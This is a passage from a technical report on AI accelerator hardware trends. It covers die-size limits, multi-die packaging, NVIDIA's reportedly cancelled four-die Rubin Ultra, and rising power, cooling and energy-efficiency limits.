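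Measurements on the TPU v4 suggest that an accelerator with good data reuse can perform well with less SRAM than its designers might want. Switching on an extra block of memory raised its SRAM from 32 MB to 160 MB, but performance rose only 1.18-fold. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) found that Groq's chips, which keep a model's weights entirely in SRAM, deliver only 0.11 times as much compute per square millimetre as the H100. Part of the gap is due to Groq's older process. The wafer-sized CS-3 from Cerebras also relies on SRAM but roughly matches the H100 on this measure, so a large amount of on-chip memory does not by itself prevent a high density of compute.

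## The maximum die size and accelerators built from several dies

When transistors per square millimetre increase by only 6–10% a year, a much faster accelerator needs more silicon than one die can provide. NVIDIA's largest data-centre die grew from 610 mm² in 2016 to 815 mm² in 2017, close to the reticle limit of 858 mm², and its successors have all stayed near that size. Die area, one of the five factors behind compute per accelerator, has therefore contributed almost nothing to its growth for nine years.

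Since Blackwell, accelerators have gained silicon by adding dies. TSMC plans packages that hold about ten large dies, so adding dies could in principle keep compute per accelerator growing at its old pace for several years. But NVIDIA reportedly gave up its first attempt to go from two dies to four, and adding dies does not increase compute per wafer.

### Where the reticle limit comes from

A lithography mask is a square plate about 152 mm on a side. Its edges must stay clear for handling and alignment, which leaves room for a pattern of 104 by 132 mm. The machine projects this pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its width and height, so each exposure covers 26 by 33 mm. The reduction makes masks easier to produce because their features can be four times as large as those on the chip.

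The lithography machine lights a narrow strip of the mask at a time and scans along the field's longer side, so the optics limit the field's width to 26 mm and the mask plate limits its length to 33 mm. Lengthening the field would require a larger plate and new equipment to write, inspect and carry the masks, while widening it would require larger optics.

Defects also make large dies expensive. If defects occur at random with density *D*, the chance that a die of area *A* has none is e^(−*D* × *A*). At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a die of 858 mm² has a 42% chance of being perfect, and a die half that size has a 65% chance. NVIDIA can still use many of its imperfect dies because they have spare processing blocks.

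High-NA lithography halves the exposure field. Numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and it rises from 0.33 on current extreme-ultraviolet machines to 0.55 on high-NA ones. Both kinds of machine reflect light off the mask, and the light arrives about 6° from the perpendicular to keep the incoming and outgoing beams apart. With fourfold reduction, each beam spreads 4.7° to either side at the mask on a current machine, which is just narrow enough to keep them separate. At an NA of 0.55, each would spread 7.9° and the beams would overlap.

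The designers of high-NA machines solved this by reducing the pattern eightfold in the scanning direction and fourfold in the other. That cuts the spread in the critical direction to 3.9°, but the same mask now covers only 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm². To make a die as large as NVIDIA's, a manufacturer would have to join two exposures almost perfectly. It could instead split the design into two smaller dies, which would double the number of dies per package without adding silicon.

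TSMC does not plan to use high-NA machines for A12 or A13, so their smaller field should not affect NVIDIA's dies before about 2030. *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026) contrasts this restraint in lithography with the company's bolder spending elsewhere, including on an advanced packaging plant it plans to open in Arizona by 2029.

### How a package holds more silicon than one exposure

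TSMC's main packaging method for accelerators is CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. In its original form, the dies sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that contains wires but usually no transistors. The wires are much finer than those on a circuit board, so thousands can run between neighbouring dies. They are also coarse enough for a lithography machine to join the patterns from adjacent exposures, so an interposer can exceed the reticle limit.

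A very large silicon interposer is fragile and expensive. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, a newer version of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, in which most of the interposer is organic material and small silicon bridges provide dense wiring only where two dies meet. Intel's EMIB places similar bridges inside the substrate, the board that carries the whole assembly.

TSMC measures package size by the number of reticle fields the interposer covers. It now produces a 5.5-reticle version and plans a 14-reticle one for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026) gives the sizes in between and the later memory counts.

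| Size in reticles | Area (mm²) | Production | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 4,700 | 2026 | up to 12 |
| 9.5 | 8,200 | 2027 | 12 or more |
| 14 | 12,000 | 2028 | 20 |
| More than 14 | over 12,000 | 2029 | up to 24 |

TSMC claims that a package in 2029 could hold 48 times as many compute transistors as one in 2024. That figure compares 24 stacked dies on A14 with two dies on N7, so a factor of 12 comes from adding dies and a factor of 4 from denser transistors. Tom's Hardware points out that the N7 baseline overstates the gain, because Blackwell already used an N5-class process in 2024. Adjusting the baseline with TSMC's own density figures reduces the gain to about 27-fold.

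Even the corrected gain would outpace every historical trend at 16 bits, if customers built such a package and could use all its transistors. But TSMC's packaging roadmap lists what the company expects to be able to make, and its dates can change. TSMC (2025) scheduled volume production of SoW-X, a wafer-sized package, for 2027, but a year later the date had moved to 2029.

Manufacturers can also put one die on top of another and bond their metal contacts directly. Two stacked dies take up the area of one, and signals between them travel a very short distance. TSMC plans to offer stacks of two A14 dies in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as stacks of two N2 dies. The lower die is harder to cool, which has so far limited stacking mostly to combinations of logic and cache.

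Cerebras makes one processor from a whole wafer instead of cutting the wafer into dies. Its WSE-3, the processor in the CS-3 system, covers 46,225 mm², or 57 times the area of the H100's die. The lithography machine still exposes one field at a time, but extra wiring crosses the gaps where a saw would normally cut. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a processor of this size would have about 46 defects, so it needs spare cores and wiring that can route around the broken ones. Since its compute per square millimetre is close to the H100's, one WSE-3 has the compute of more than 50 H100s, but a cap on the number of packages would count it as one.

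### What the second die contributed

The step from the H100 to the B200 looks very different per die than per accelerator. Dense BF16 throughput rose from 0.99 to 2.25 petaFLOP/s in the 1,000-watt version of the B200, a gain of about 2.3-fold. But the B200 has two dies, so each one provides 1.125 petaFLOP/s:

> 2.25 ÷ 2 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.14

In two years, the throughput of a full-sized NVIDIA die rose by only 14%, or 26% for the 1,200-watt version. Both figures probably understate what NVIDIA's designers achieved, because the manufacturing process barely changed and each B200 die has a smaller power budget. Dividing TDP by the number of dies gives 500 or 600 watts, compared with 700 for the H100.

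Rubin is a better guide to the longer trend because it moved to a denser process. Each of its dies provides 2 petaFLOP/s. The wafer figures below assume 63 dies on a standard 300 mm wafer and ignore defects.

| | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 per accelerator (petaFLOP/s) | 0.99 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Dense BF16 per die (petaFLOP/s) | 0.99 | 1.125 | 2 |
| Accelerators per wafer | 63 | 31 | 31 |
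| Dense BF16 per wafer (petaFLOP/s) | 62 | 71 | 126 |

From the H100 to Rubin, throughput grew 42% a year per accelerator and 19% a year per die. The second die accounts for half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Without it, NVIDIA's accelerators would have fallen well behind Epoch AI's trend of 36% a year.

Putting more dies in each accelerator does not increase the total compute a factory can supply from a fixed number of wafers. That total depends on the number of dies per wafer and the compute per die. For example, a thousand wafers yield 63,000 single-die accelerators or 31,500 two-die ones, and the total throughput is the same if the dies are equally fast.

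The growth rate to use in a forecast of the world's AI compute therefore depends on what is scarce. If wafers are scarce, the 19% figure applies to 16-bit arithmetic. Under a production cap, packages are scarce but wafers may not be, so the manufacturer can use more wafers per unit it is allowed to sell. A million H100s need about 16,000 defect-free wafers. A million accelerators with four dies of the same size would need about 63,000, and four times as much of everything else that goes with each die, including memory if the amount per die stays the same.

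### AMD and Google count dies differently

AMD has used many small dies instead of a few large ones. The MI300X, released in 2023, has eight compute dies of about 115 mm² each, stacked on four larger dies that hold cache and connections. The compute dies total about 920 mm², slightly more than a single NVIDIA die.

According to AMD, which presented the MI455X in January 2026, the accelerator has 12 compute and input/output dies with 320 billion transistors in total. NVIDIA's Rubin has two compute dies and 336 billion transistors. A limit on the number of dies would therefore treat the MI455X as several times the size of Rubin, although they have almost the same number of transistors. Silicon area is harder to manipulate by splitting dies, but it has to be adjusted for the manufacturing process, because a square millimetre of N2 holds more logic than one of N3.

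Google went from one compute die to two with Ironwood, its 2025 accelerator. Google exposes the two dies to software as separate devices, whereas NVIDIA presents Blackwell's dies as one GPU. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) treats better chips, several dies in a package and several chips in a server as three ways to scale up the same computing node. What counts as one accelerator depends partly on packaging and software, and companies could redefine it if a treaty gave them a reason to.

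### What limits the size of a package

Large packages bend because their materials expand by different amounts when heated. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per °C, and the organic material in a substrate by about 15. If an assembly 100 mm long cools by 200 °C after soldering, the organic part would shrink about 0.24 mm more than the silicon if the two were not bonded. The solder bumps under the dies are only a few hundredths of a millimetre tall, so even slight bending can break a connection or prevent it from forming. For a given mismatch and thickness, the height of the bend rises with the square of the package's length.

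Assembly also leaves less room for error as the number of parts rises. TSMC vice president Yuan Li-pen put the yield of the 5.5-reticle package above 98%, according to *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026). The article also cites a reported yield of about 90% for EMIB-T, the latest version of Intel's bridge technology.

Suppose a package with two compute dies and 12 memory stacks has a yield of 98%, and each of these 14 parts fails independently. Each part then has a 99.86% chance of working after assembly, and a package with ten dies and 20 stacks would have a yield of 96%. If the smaller package's yield were 90%, the larger one's would be only 80%. The real decline would probably be steeper, since larger packages bend more. Each failed package can also waste ten good dies.

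The shape of the wafer adds to the cost. A square interposer of 12,000 mm² is about 110 mm on a side, and only three fit on a round 300 mm wafer, using about half its area. TSMC is developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议* (龙, 2026) gives one planned panel size as 515 by 510 mm, which would hold 16 such squares and use 73% of the area. Volume production is due in late 2028 or the first half of 2029. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that the company's alternative packaging methods needed about another year to mature before volume production (CNA, *台積電：正開發其他先進封裝方案*, 2026).

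Memory stacks need space at the edges of the compute dies. Each die in a square of four has two edges facing outward, but most dies in two rows of five have only one. TSMC's 14-reticle package has about two memory stacks for each large compute die, while Rubin has four. Unless each stack becomes twice as fast, a ten-die accelerator would have less memory bandwidth per die than Rubin, and more of its arithmetic units would sit idle during work that reuses little data.

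The links between dies use energy too. Blackwell's 10-terabyte-per-second link carries 80 trillion bits per second. At half a picojoule per bit, a typical figure for short connections inside a package, the link would need 40 watts. Sending the same traffic across a circuit board at 5 picojoules per bit would take 400 watts, which is a strong reason to keep dies in the same package. But in a larger package, data often must cross several dies to reach its destination, and each crossing uses more energy and adds delay.

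Unlike the mask, these problems set no firm maximum. Engineers can use stiffer materials, better assembly tools and faster memory. TSMC also expects its capacity for CoWoS and die stacking to grow more than 80% a year through 2027, according to Chang and Chao. The difficulty is getting a larger package to work by the date on the roadmap.

### Rubin Ultra and the attempt to use four dies

Two-die packages are now a proven product. The first production shipments of Rubin brought NVIDIA nearly $20 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, as Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports. Rubin Ultra was supposed to be the next step. NVIDIA's March 2026 roadmap scheduled it for 2027 with four compute dies and a terabyte of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026).

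On 29 June 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote on X that NVIDIA had cancelled this version over "manufacturing execution concerns" and replaced it with a version that is half the size and has about half the real-world performance. Exame's *Nvidia cancela versão mais ambiciosa de próximo chip de IA, diz site* (2026) adds that the new version has two compute dies and eight memory stacks instead of 16.

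The reported cause was warping. With four dies arranged two by two, the substrate bent in several directions and the dies no longer made full contact. Exame attributes this account to SemiAnalysis, while 龙 credits another firm, Global Semi Research. The account is compatible with TSMC's 98% yield for its 5.5-reticle package, because that package holds at most 12 memory stacks. Rubin Ultra was supposed to have 16, so NVIDIA would have needed a larger package than the one TSMC has in production.

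Some readers accused SemiAnalysis of bias against NVIDIA and of repeating news from March. The second complaint supports the claim more than it weakens it, because it means similar reports had already come from Taiwan. The accusation of bias fits poorly with SemiAnalysis's forecast at the time that NVIDIA's data-centre revenue would beat Wall Street's expectations by 20%. Cnews.cz's *Narazily AI ambice Nvidie na realitu* notes that a roadmap NVIDIA showed in June no longer included the four-die version.

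NVIDIA did not comment on the cancellation when the reports appeared. In July it told Bloomberg that its "road map is intact", but it was responding to a different SemiAnalysis report, about a delay to the Kyber rack designed to hold Rubin Ultra (Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Climbs Over 1%*). The reported cause of that delay was a circuit board in the rack (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). NVIDIA's statement therefore doesn't settle whether the number of dies has changed, and the cancellation remains likely but unconfirmed.

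The change might matter little for a whole rack. Cnews.cz describes reports that NVIDIA would keep the total number of dies the same by fitting twice as many two-die accelerators. The rack would still lose some performance, because signals between packages travel farther and usually more slowly. NVIDIA's rack links carry 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU, about a third of the bandwidth between Blackwell's two dies.

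Under a production cap, the difference between a four-die and a two-die Rubin Ultra would be large. If its dies are as fast as Rubin's, the four-die version would provide 8 petaFLOP/s of dense BF16 and the two-die version 4. Measured from the faster B200 in 2024, compute per accelerator would grow 47% a year with four dies or 17% with two. Epoch AI's trend is 36% a year, so a manufacturing problem in one package is enough to move growth from above the trend to below it.

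### Rubin HPC and Feynman

NVIDIA has two further products due in 2028 that might contain more silicon than Rubin. One is Rubin HPC, an accelerator for scientific simulation announced on 16 November 2026. NVIDIA promises "more than 50,000" CUDA cores, its ordinary cores, on one GPU, as quoted in *NVIDIA Announces Rubin HPC GPU At SC26* (2026). Rubin has 28,672.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) infers that Rubin HPC may have four dies. Two of the current dies would not be enough, because they would have only 31,744 cores even with every processing block switched on. Four dies, each with as many active blocks as one of Rubin's, would have 57,344 cores, which fits NVIDIA's description.

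However, a new die design could also reach that number. GB202, a single die that NVIDIA uses in gaming and workstation cards, has up to 24,576 CUDA cores, according to Hardwareluxx's *Rubin HPC* (2026). Two such dies would have 49,152, almost enough, even though GB202 uses an older process than Rubin. NVIDIA could also make room for more ordinary cores by shrinking the Tensor Cores, which are less useful for many simulations. The core count therefore does not prove that there are four dies, though four remain the simpler explanation because NVIDIA could reuse an existing design.

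If Rubin HPC has four dies, as inferred, it would revive the plan for a four-die accelerator, but late. With the same BF16 throughput per die as Rubin, it would reach 8 petaFLOP/s in 2028, which is growth of 34% a year since the B200. NVIDIA has not published Rubin HPC's throughput at any precision, and a chip designed for simulation could be slower than that at AI work.

Feynman, NVIDIA's next full generation, is supposed to stack its dies. Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, confirmed this in March 2026, according to heise's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026). Feynman will probably use a node older than A14, since TSMC's stacks of two A14 dies are not due until a year after Feynman.

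| Accelerator | Expected | Announced by NVIDIA | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Four compute dies, in March 2026 | Cancellation of that version and its two-die replacement |
| Rubin HPC | 2028 | More than 50,000 CUDA cores on one GPU | Number of dies and AI throughput |
| Feynman | 2028 | Stacked dies and custom memory | Total number of dies, throughput and cooling |

Stacking would ease the problem that reportedly stopped Rubin Ultra. Four compute dies in two stacks take up about as much area as Rubin's two, so the package could stay small enough to remain flat. The stacks would still use as much wafer area as four unstacked dies, and all their heat would have to leave through half the area. heise reports that manufacturers have not yet solved how to cool the lower dies in mass production and that Feynman could draw more than 2,000 watts. If the lower dies have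 to run at a reduced clock rate, doubling the number of dies will less than double throughput.

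## Heat, power delivery and cooling

Nearly all the electricity an accelerator uses turns into heat. Extra dies and transistors therefore raise its compute only if the server can supply more power and remove the extra heat. Between 2022, when NVIDIA released the H100, and 2026, higher thermal design power (TDP) accounts for at least two-thirds of the growth in dense BF16 throughput per NVIDIA accelerator, measured on a logarithmic scale.

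### Why denser chips run hotter

Dennard scaling kept the heat per square millimetre steady for about three decades. When engineers shrink every dimension by 30%, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Each has 0.7 times the capacitance and can switch about 1.4 times as fast. If the voltage also falls by 30%, the heat per area hardly changes:

> 2 (transistors) × 0.7 (capacitance) × 0.7² (voltage squared) × 1.4 (clock rate) ≈ 1

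Lowering the supply voltage as transistors shrank stopped working in the mid-2000s because transistors leak current when switched off. A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow. But at room temperature, even an ideal conventional transistor needs a 60-millivolt drop in gate voltage to cut its leakage tenfold. That number comes from the thermal motion of electrons, so shrinking the transistor does not change it. Lowering the threshold by 120 millivolts therefore makes such a transistor leak 100 times as much when it is off.

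Supply voltages fell from 5 volts in the 1980s to about 1.2 volts by the time leakage became too large to ignore. Twenty years later, Rubin runs at about 0.82 volts, according to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026), a design study for satellites that run AI models. If the voltage stays the same, shrinking transistor dimensions by 30% doubles the heat per area at the faster clock speed the shrink allows, and raises it 1.4-fold at the old speed.

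The energy of a single switch shows how tight the heat budget has become. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, simulated a current gate-all-around transistor and found a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads (an attofarad is 10⁻¹⁸ farads). At 0.82 volts, one switch then takes

> 64 × 10⁻¹⁸ × 0.82² ≈ 43 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or 43 attojoules

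If all 336 billion of Rubin's transistors switched in every cycle at 2.38 GHz, they would produce about 34 kilowatts of heat. Rubin is rated at around 2 kilowatts, so only about one transistor in 17 can switch in an average cycle. The true share is lower because wires account for up to half of the energy. This estimate is rough because Rubin uses the older FinFETs, but it shows why designers cannot have every new transistor switch in every cycle.

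### TDP and power density since 2017

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| TDP (watts) | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,000–1,200 | 1,400 | 1,800–2,300 |
| TDP per compute die (watts) | 300 | 400 | 700 | 500–600 | 700 | 900–1,150 |
| TDP per mm² of compute die (watts) | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.63–0.75 | 0.88 | 1.13–1.44 |

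The last row assumes that each die from the B200 onward measures 800 mm². The likely explanation for Rubin's two figures comes from Chu and colleagues, who describe them as two default power settings on the same hardware, one for the best performance per watt and one for the highest performance. Customers can also set any lower limit in software. AMD's competing MI455X should draw about 1.7 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware, so high power is not unique to NVIDIA.

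The table overstates the compute dies' power density, because TDP covers the whole package, including the memory stacks. NVIDIA now lists 19.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for Rubin, down from 22 in its June 2026 datasheet. If moving one bit takes 3 picojoules, an assumption rather than a published figure, that traffic uses about 460 watts, compared with about 80 watts for the H100's slower memory. Subtracting memory power from each chip's TDP leaves 0.76 watts per mm² for the H100 and 0.84 to 1.15 for Rubin, a much smaller rise than the table shows.

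TDP growth has accelerated, so the long-run rate of 8.6% a year from Del Sozzo and colleagues understates recent growth. From 171 watts in 2007, the start of their series, TDP rose about 6% a year to the V100, then 18% a year to the H100, and then 27% or 35% a year to Rubin, depending on Rubin's power setting. Their series ends with 1,100 watts for the B300, which they inferred from an eight-GPU server, but the rack version draws 1,400 watts.

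Much of the recent acceleration in power per accelerator comes from the addition of a second die. Power per die rose only 6% to 13% a year between the H100 and Rubin. Ten more years of growth at 8.6% a year would take an accelerator from 1,800 watts to about 4,100, while growth at 27% a year would take it to nearly 20,000.

### Throughput per watt at a fixed precision

Dividing dense throughput by TDP gives a rough measure of energy efficiency.

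| TeraFLOP/s per watt | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin at 1,800 W | Rubin at 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1.4 | 2.1–2.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| FP8 | none | none | 2.8 | 4.2–4.5 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| FP4 | none | none | none | 8.3–9.0 | 19.4 | 15.2 |

At 16 bits, throughput per watt rose about 1.5-fold from the H100 to the B200, then stalled with Rubin. Rubin's throughput is well supported, since NVIDIA's datasheet and current specification page both list 4 petaFLOP/s of dense BF16. Its power is less certain, because NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in the datasheet's performance comparisons but does not say which power setting the 4 petaFLOP/s figure applies to. The change in efficiency from the B200 to Rubin could therefore be anything from a 7% gain to a 23% loss.

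BF16 throughput per watt stalled mostly because NVIDIA widened Rubin's Tensor Cores only for FP8 and FP4. FP8 throughput per watt roughly doubled. If Rubin had kept Blackwell's two-to-one ratio between FP8 and BF16, it would reach 8.75 petaFLOP/s in BF16, or 4.9 teraFLOP/s per watt at the lower power setting. That is an upper bound, because wider 16-bit multipliers would have used more power and area. Even so, the design choice could account for the whole missing gain.

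It probably isn't the only cause. Rubin's clock is 25% faster than Blackwell's. TSMC advertised that N3E would either use about a third less power than N5 at the same speed or run about 18% faster at the same power, so a 25% faster clock would use up the entire saving. Rubin's memory is also 2.4 times as fast as the B200's, which would add about 270 watts at 3 picojoules per bit.

The table may also understate the efficiency of a chip running BF16. TDP has to cover the most demanding work, which on Rubin is probably low-precision arithmetic with the memory busy, and BF16 work may draw less power. Chips can also draw more than their TDP. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a computer architecture textbook that puts TDP at about two-thirds of peak power.

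NVIDIA's projections for whole applications imply moderate gains in performance per watt. In its datasheet, NVIDIA projects FP8 training up to six times as fast as on Grace Hopper, which pairs a Hopper GPU with a CPU, and assumes 700 watts for each Hopper GPU. This is up to 2.3 times the speed per watt, compared with a 3.4-fold rise in peak FP8 throughput per watt since the H100. For scientific simulations, the projected speedup is up to fourfold, or 1.6-fold per watt.

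*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that engineering samples of the Rubin rack ran the language model DeepSeek R1 with 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of a Blackwell rack. But generating text also depends on memory, networking and software, so the improvement is weak evidence that arithmetic itself takes less energy.

Between the H100 and Rubin, BF16 throughput per NVIDIA accelerator grew 42% a year, mostly through higher power. At Rubin's lower power setting, TDP grew 27% a year and throughput per watt grew 12%. At the higher setting, the rates are 35% and 5%. By contrast, efficiency gains of 55% a year supplied most of the growth that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured from 2007 to 2025.

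### Supplying more than 2,000 amperes

Because supply voltage is no longer falling much, accelerators that use more power need more current. An 1,800-watt accelerator would need about 2,200 amperes if all its power arrived at 0.82 volts. The power a conductor loses as heat grows with the square of the current. At that current, a path with a resistance of 10 millionths of an ohm would waste 48 watts and lower the voltage by 22 millivolts, almost 3% of the supply voltage.

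Designers reduce losses by sending power at a higher voltage and converting it as close to the chip as they can. Chu and colleagues report that the board holding two Rubin GPUs and a CPU receives power at 50 volts, which converters on the board reduce to 12 volts and then to about 1 volt. The equivalent Blackwell board received power at 12 volts. The new board draws about 4,800 watts, which takes 96 amperes at 50 volts but would take 400 amperes at 12. Because resistive loss rises with the square of the current, the higher voltage cuts the loss in the same wiring about 17-fold.

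The board also shares its power between chips. When both GPUs run at 2,300 watts, the CPU gets 200 watts, but it can draw more when the GPUs are less busy. In the rack, capacitors absorb sudden swings in demand. NVIDIA says this lowers peak power during training by 13%, according to ServeTheHome, and expects its power-management measures together to allow up to 40% more GPUs within the same power supply. These measures help a data centre run more accelerators, but they do not raise each accelerator's peak compute.

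### From the transistor to the water

Heat leaves a die through a series of layers. From the transistors it passes through the silicon, a thin layer of filler, a metal lid, a second filler layer and the base of a cold plate, a metal block with water running through it. Each layer has a thermal resistance, the number of degrees its two sides differ for every watt that flows through. Resistances in series add up, so

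> transistor temperature = coolant temperature + power × total thermal resistance

NVIDIA designed Rubin for water that enters at 45°C. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that its transistors then reach 85–90°C at 1,800 watts, and they give 105°C as NVIDIA's limit. Taking the middle of their range, the total resistance is

> (87.5 − 45) ÷ 1,800 ≈ 0.024°C per watt

The transistors would be at about 99°C at 2,300 watts and would reach 105°C at roughly 2,500 watts. Rubin's higher power setting is therefore close to the most this cooling system can handle at this water temperature, assuming the estimates are right and the heat spreads evenly. In practice, the busiest circuits are hotter than the average, so the margin is smaller.

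The silicon accounts for only 7°C of the 42.5°C, because a layer 0.75 mm thick over 1,600 mm² of die, with a conductivity of 120 watts per metre per degree, has a resistance of about 0.004°C per watt. Most of the rest comes from the fillers, the lid, the cold plate and the water, all of which engineers can improve without changing the transistors.

A chip becomes less efficient well before it reaches its temperature limit. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolate that with 60°C water, a chip like Rubin would run 14% slower and use 29% more energy per token. With a radiator at 25°C and much better heat transfer, it would run up to 17% faster on 20% less energy. They have not tested these figures on hardware, but the direction of the effect is right because leakage rises with temperature and cooler transistors can run at a lower voltage.

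### Air, cold plates, boiling and etched channels

Lack of space limits air cooling before any physical law does. A given volume of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature. To remove 1,800 watts from an accelerator while warming by 15°C, air would have to flow past it at 100 litres per second, whereas water would need to flow at only about 0.03 litres per second. A rack of 72 accelerators would need more than seven cubic metres of air every second. Manufacturers still sell air-cooled servers with 1,000-watt B200s, but those servers are large and hold only eight accelerators each.

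Water removes about 85% of the heat from each compute tray in Blackwell's rack, and fans remove the rest. Rubin's tray has no fans. Chu and colleagues also report that NVIDIA narrowed the spacing of the channels in the GPU's cold plate from 150 to 100 micrometres, which gives the water more surface to touch. NVIDIA uses liquid metal between the lid and the cold plate. Liquid metal conducts heat far better than ordinary thermal paste but corrodes copper, so both surfaces have a layer of gold.

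Designers choose 45°C cooling water because outdoor air is nearly always cooler, which often lets a simple radiator replace a refrigeration plant. Supplying water at 25°C would let the same cold plate remove about 3,400 watts before the transistors reached 105°C, but would require more electricity and equipment.

Two-phase cooling lets the liquid boil. Turning a gram of water into vapour absorbs about 540 times as much heat as warming it by 1°C, so much less liquid has to flow, and the boiling surface stays at a nearly constant temperature. Vapour chambers are sealed plates in which water boils at the hot spot and condenses elsewhere. Gaalema and colleagues cite demonstrations of them at more than 700 watts per cm², compared with Rubin's average of 113 to 144. But if a surface gets too hot, the vapour forms an insulating film and the temperature jumps, so engineers have to stay well below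 that point.

Channels etched into the back of the die let the liquid touch the silicon directly, which removes several of the layers that heat must otherwise cross. Microsoft reported in September 2025 that, in its laboratory tests, such channels removed heat up to three times as well as cold plates and cut the maximum temperature rise inside a GPU by 65%. If the same reduction applied to Rubin's whole thermal resistance, the power limit would rise from 2,500 watts to about 7,000. This is a best case based on results from a company promoting the technology. A product would also need seals, filters and channels that don't leak or clog over years of use.

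### Backside power and stacked dies

Two of the methods for fitting more transistors into an accelerator make its heat harder to remove. In a conventional die, the transistors face the package, and a thick layer of silicon separates them from the cooler. This layer conducts heat well, so it spreads heat sideways from hot spots.

Backside power delivery, which TSMC introduces with A16, removes most of that silicon. The factory bonds the front of the wafer to a second, supporting wafer, grinds the original silicon down to a thin film and builds the power wiring on the exposed side. Heat then has to reach the cooler through the signal wiring and the bond, which both contain a lot of insulating glass. Five micrometres of glass would add about 4°C at Rubin's average power density, and 20°C at a hot spot with five times the average. The thin film also spreads heat poorly, so hot spots get hotter.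 The thicker power wires waste less energy, which offsets a little of the temperature rise.

Stacking dies is worse, because it doubles the heat that has to leave through the same area. Suppose an accelerator has four of Rubin's dies in two stacks, each die still drawing 900 watts. With Rubin's cooling, the transistors would reach

> 45 + 3,600 × 0.024 ≈ 130°C

To stay at 105°C, the package would have to drop to about 2,500 watts, or 635 per die. As a rough guide to the lost performance, 20% more power raised the B200's throughput by 11%. If throughput scales the same way here, cutting each die's power by 30% lowers its throughput by about 18%, so doubling the number of dies raises the total only about 1.6-fold. This estimate overstates the gain from stacking because it ignores the extra thermal resistance between the lower die and the cooler.

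Better cooling could restore most of the loss. If thermal resistance fell by a third, the four dies could run at full power. That makes NVIDIA's plan to stack dies in Feynman in 2028 plausible, but the size of the gain depends on a cooling system that NVIDIA has not described.

### How far efficiency could still rise

If accelerators used less energy per operation, they could compute faster without getting hotter. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the limit on energy efficiency for CMOS, the technology used in nearly all digital chips. They added up the energy lost in switching transistors, in charging and discharging the capacitance of the wires between them, and in leakage. For switching, they started from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. For the wires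 and leakage, they used earlier estimates and data from existing hardware.

"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" (2023) gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule for the maximum efficiency of conventional digital chips, about 200 times that of processors at the time. NVIDIA's 2023 accelerators had no FP4 hardware, so that multiple must rest on a conversion from wider formats. The estimated limit is 240 to 310 times Rubin's efficiency, based on Rubin's actual FP4 throughput. The estimate is the geometric mean of a range, so the true limit could be several times higher or lower. It does not cover analog circuits or other alternatives to conventional digital logic.

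Closing such a gap would take 12 or 13 years at the historical rate of 55% a year, or about 60 years at the 10% a year that Dally attributes to manufacturing. The limit itself is therefore unlikely to hold back accelerators before the late 2030s.

The limit of about 430 attojoules per four-bit multiply-add would be hard to reach. Mamaluy and colleagues put the least energy for a reliable switch at about 0.4 attojoules, so 430 attojoules would be enough for roughly 1,000 such switches if the wires used no energy. Today's transistors use 30 to 50 attojoules per switch, about 100 times that minimum. Lowering the supply from 0.82 to 0.3 volts would cut this energy by a factor of 7, but transistors become very slow at such voltages. Each die would stay cool but do much less work per second, so delivering the same compute would take far more silicon.

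Mamaluy and colleagues conclude that better switches alone cannot reduce the energy of a multiply-add to the level they think future AI will need. They favour analog circuits, which replace thousands of switching events with a few movements of charge. Their range of 10 to 100 picojoules per operation for today's accelerators looks too high, because the H100's peak figures imply 0.7 picojoules at 16 bits. The low end of the range fits the H100's 64-bit arithmetic, which AI hardly uses.

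*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sets a goal of making AI 1,000 times more efficient within ten years. The paper notes that moving data now takes more energy than computing with it, and proposes stacking memory and logic in dense layers to shorten the distance. The goal includes gains from better algorithms and smaller models, so it is not a forecast for chips. A thousandfold gain would be at least three times the central estimate of the CMOS limit.

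### Whether heat is a limit or a cost

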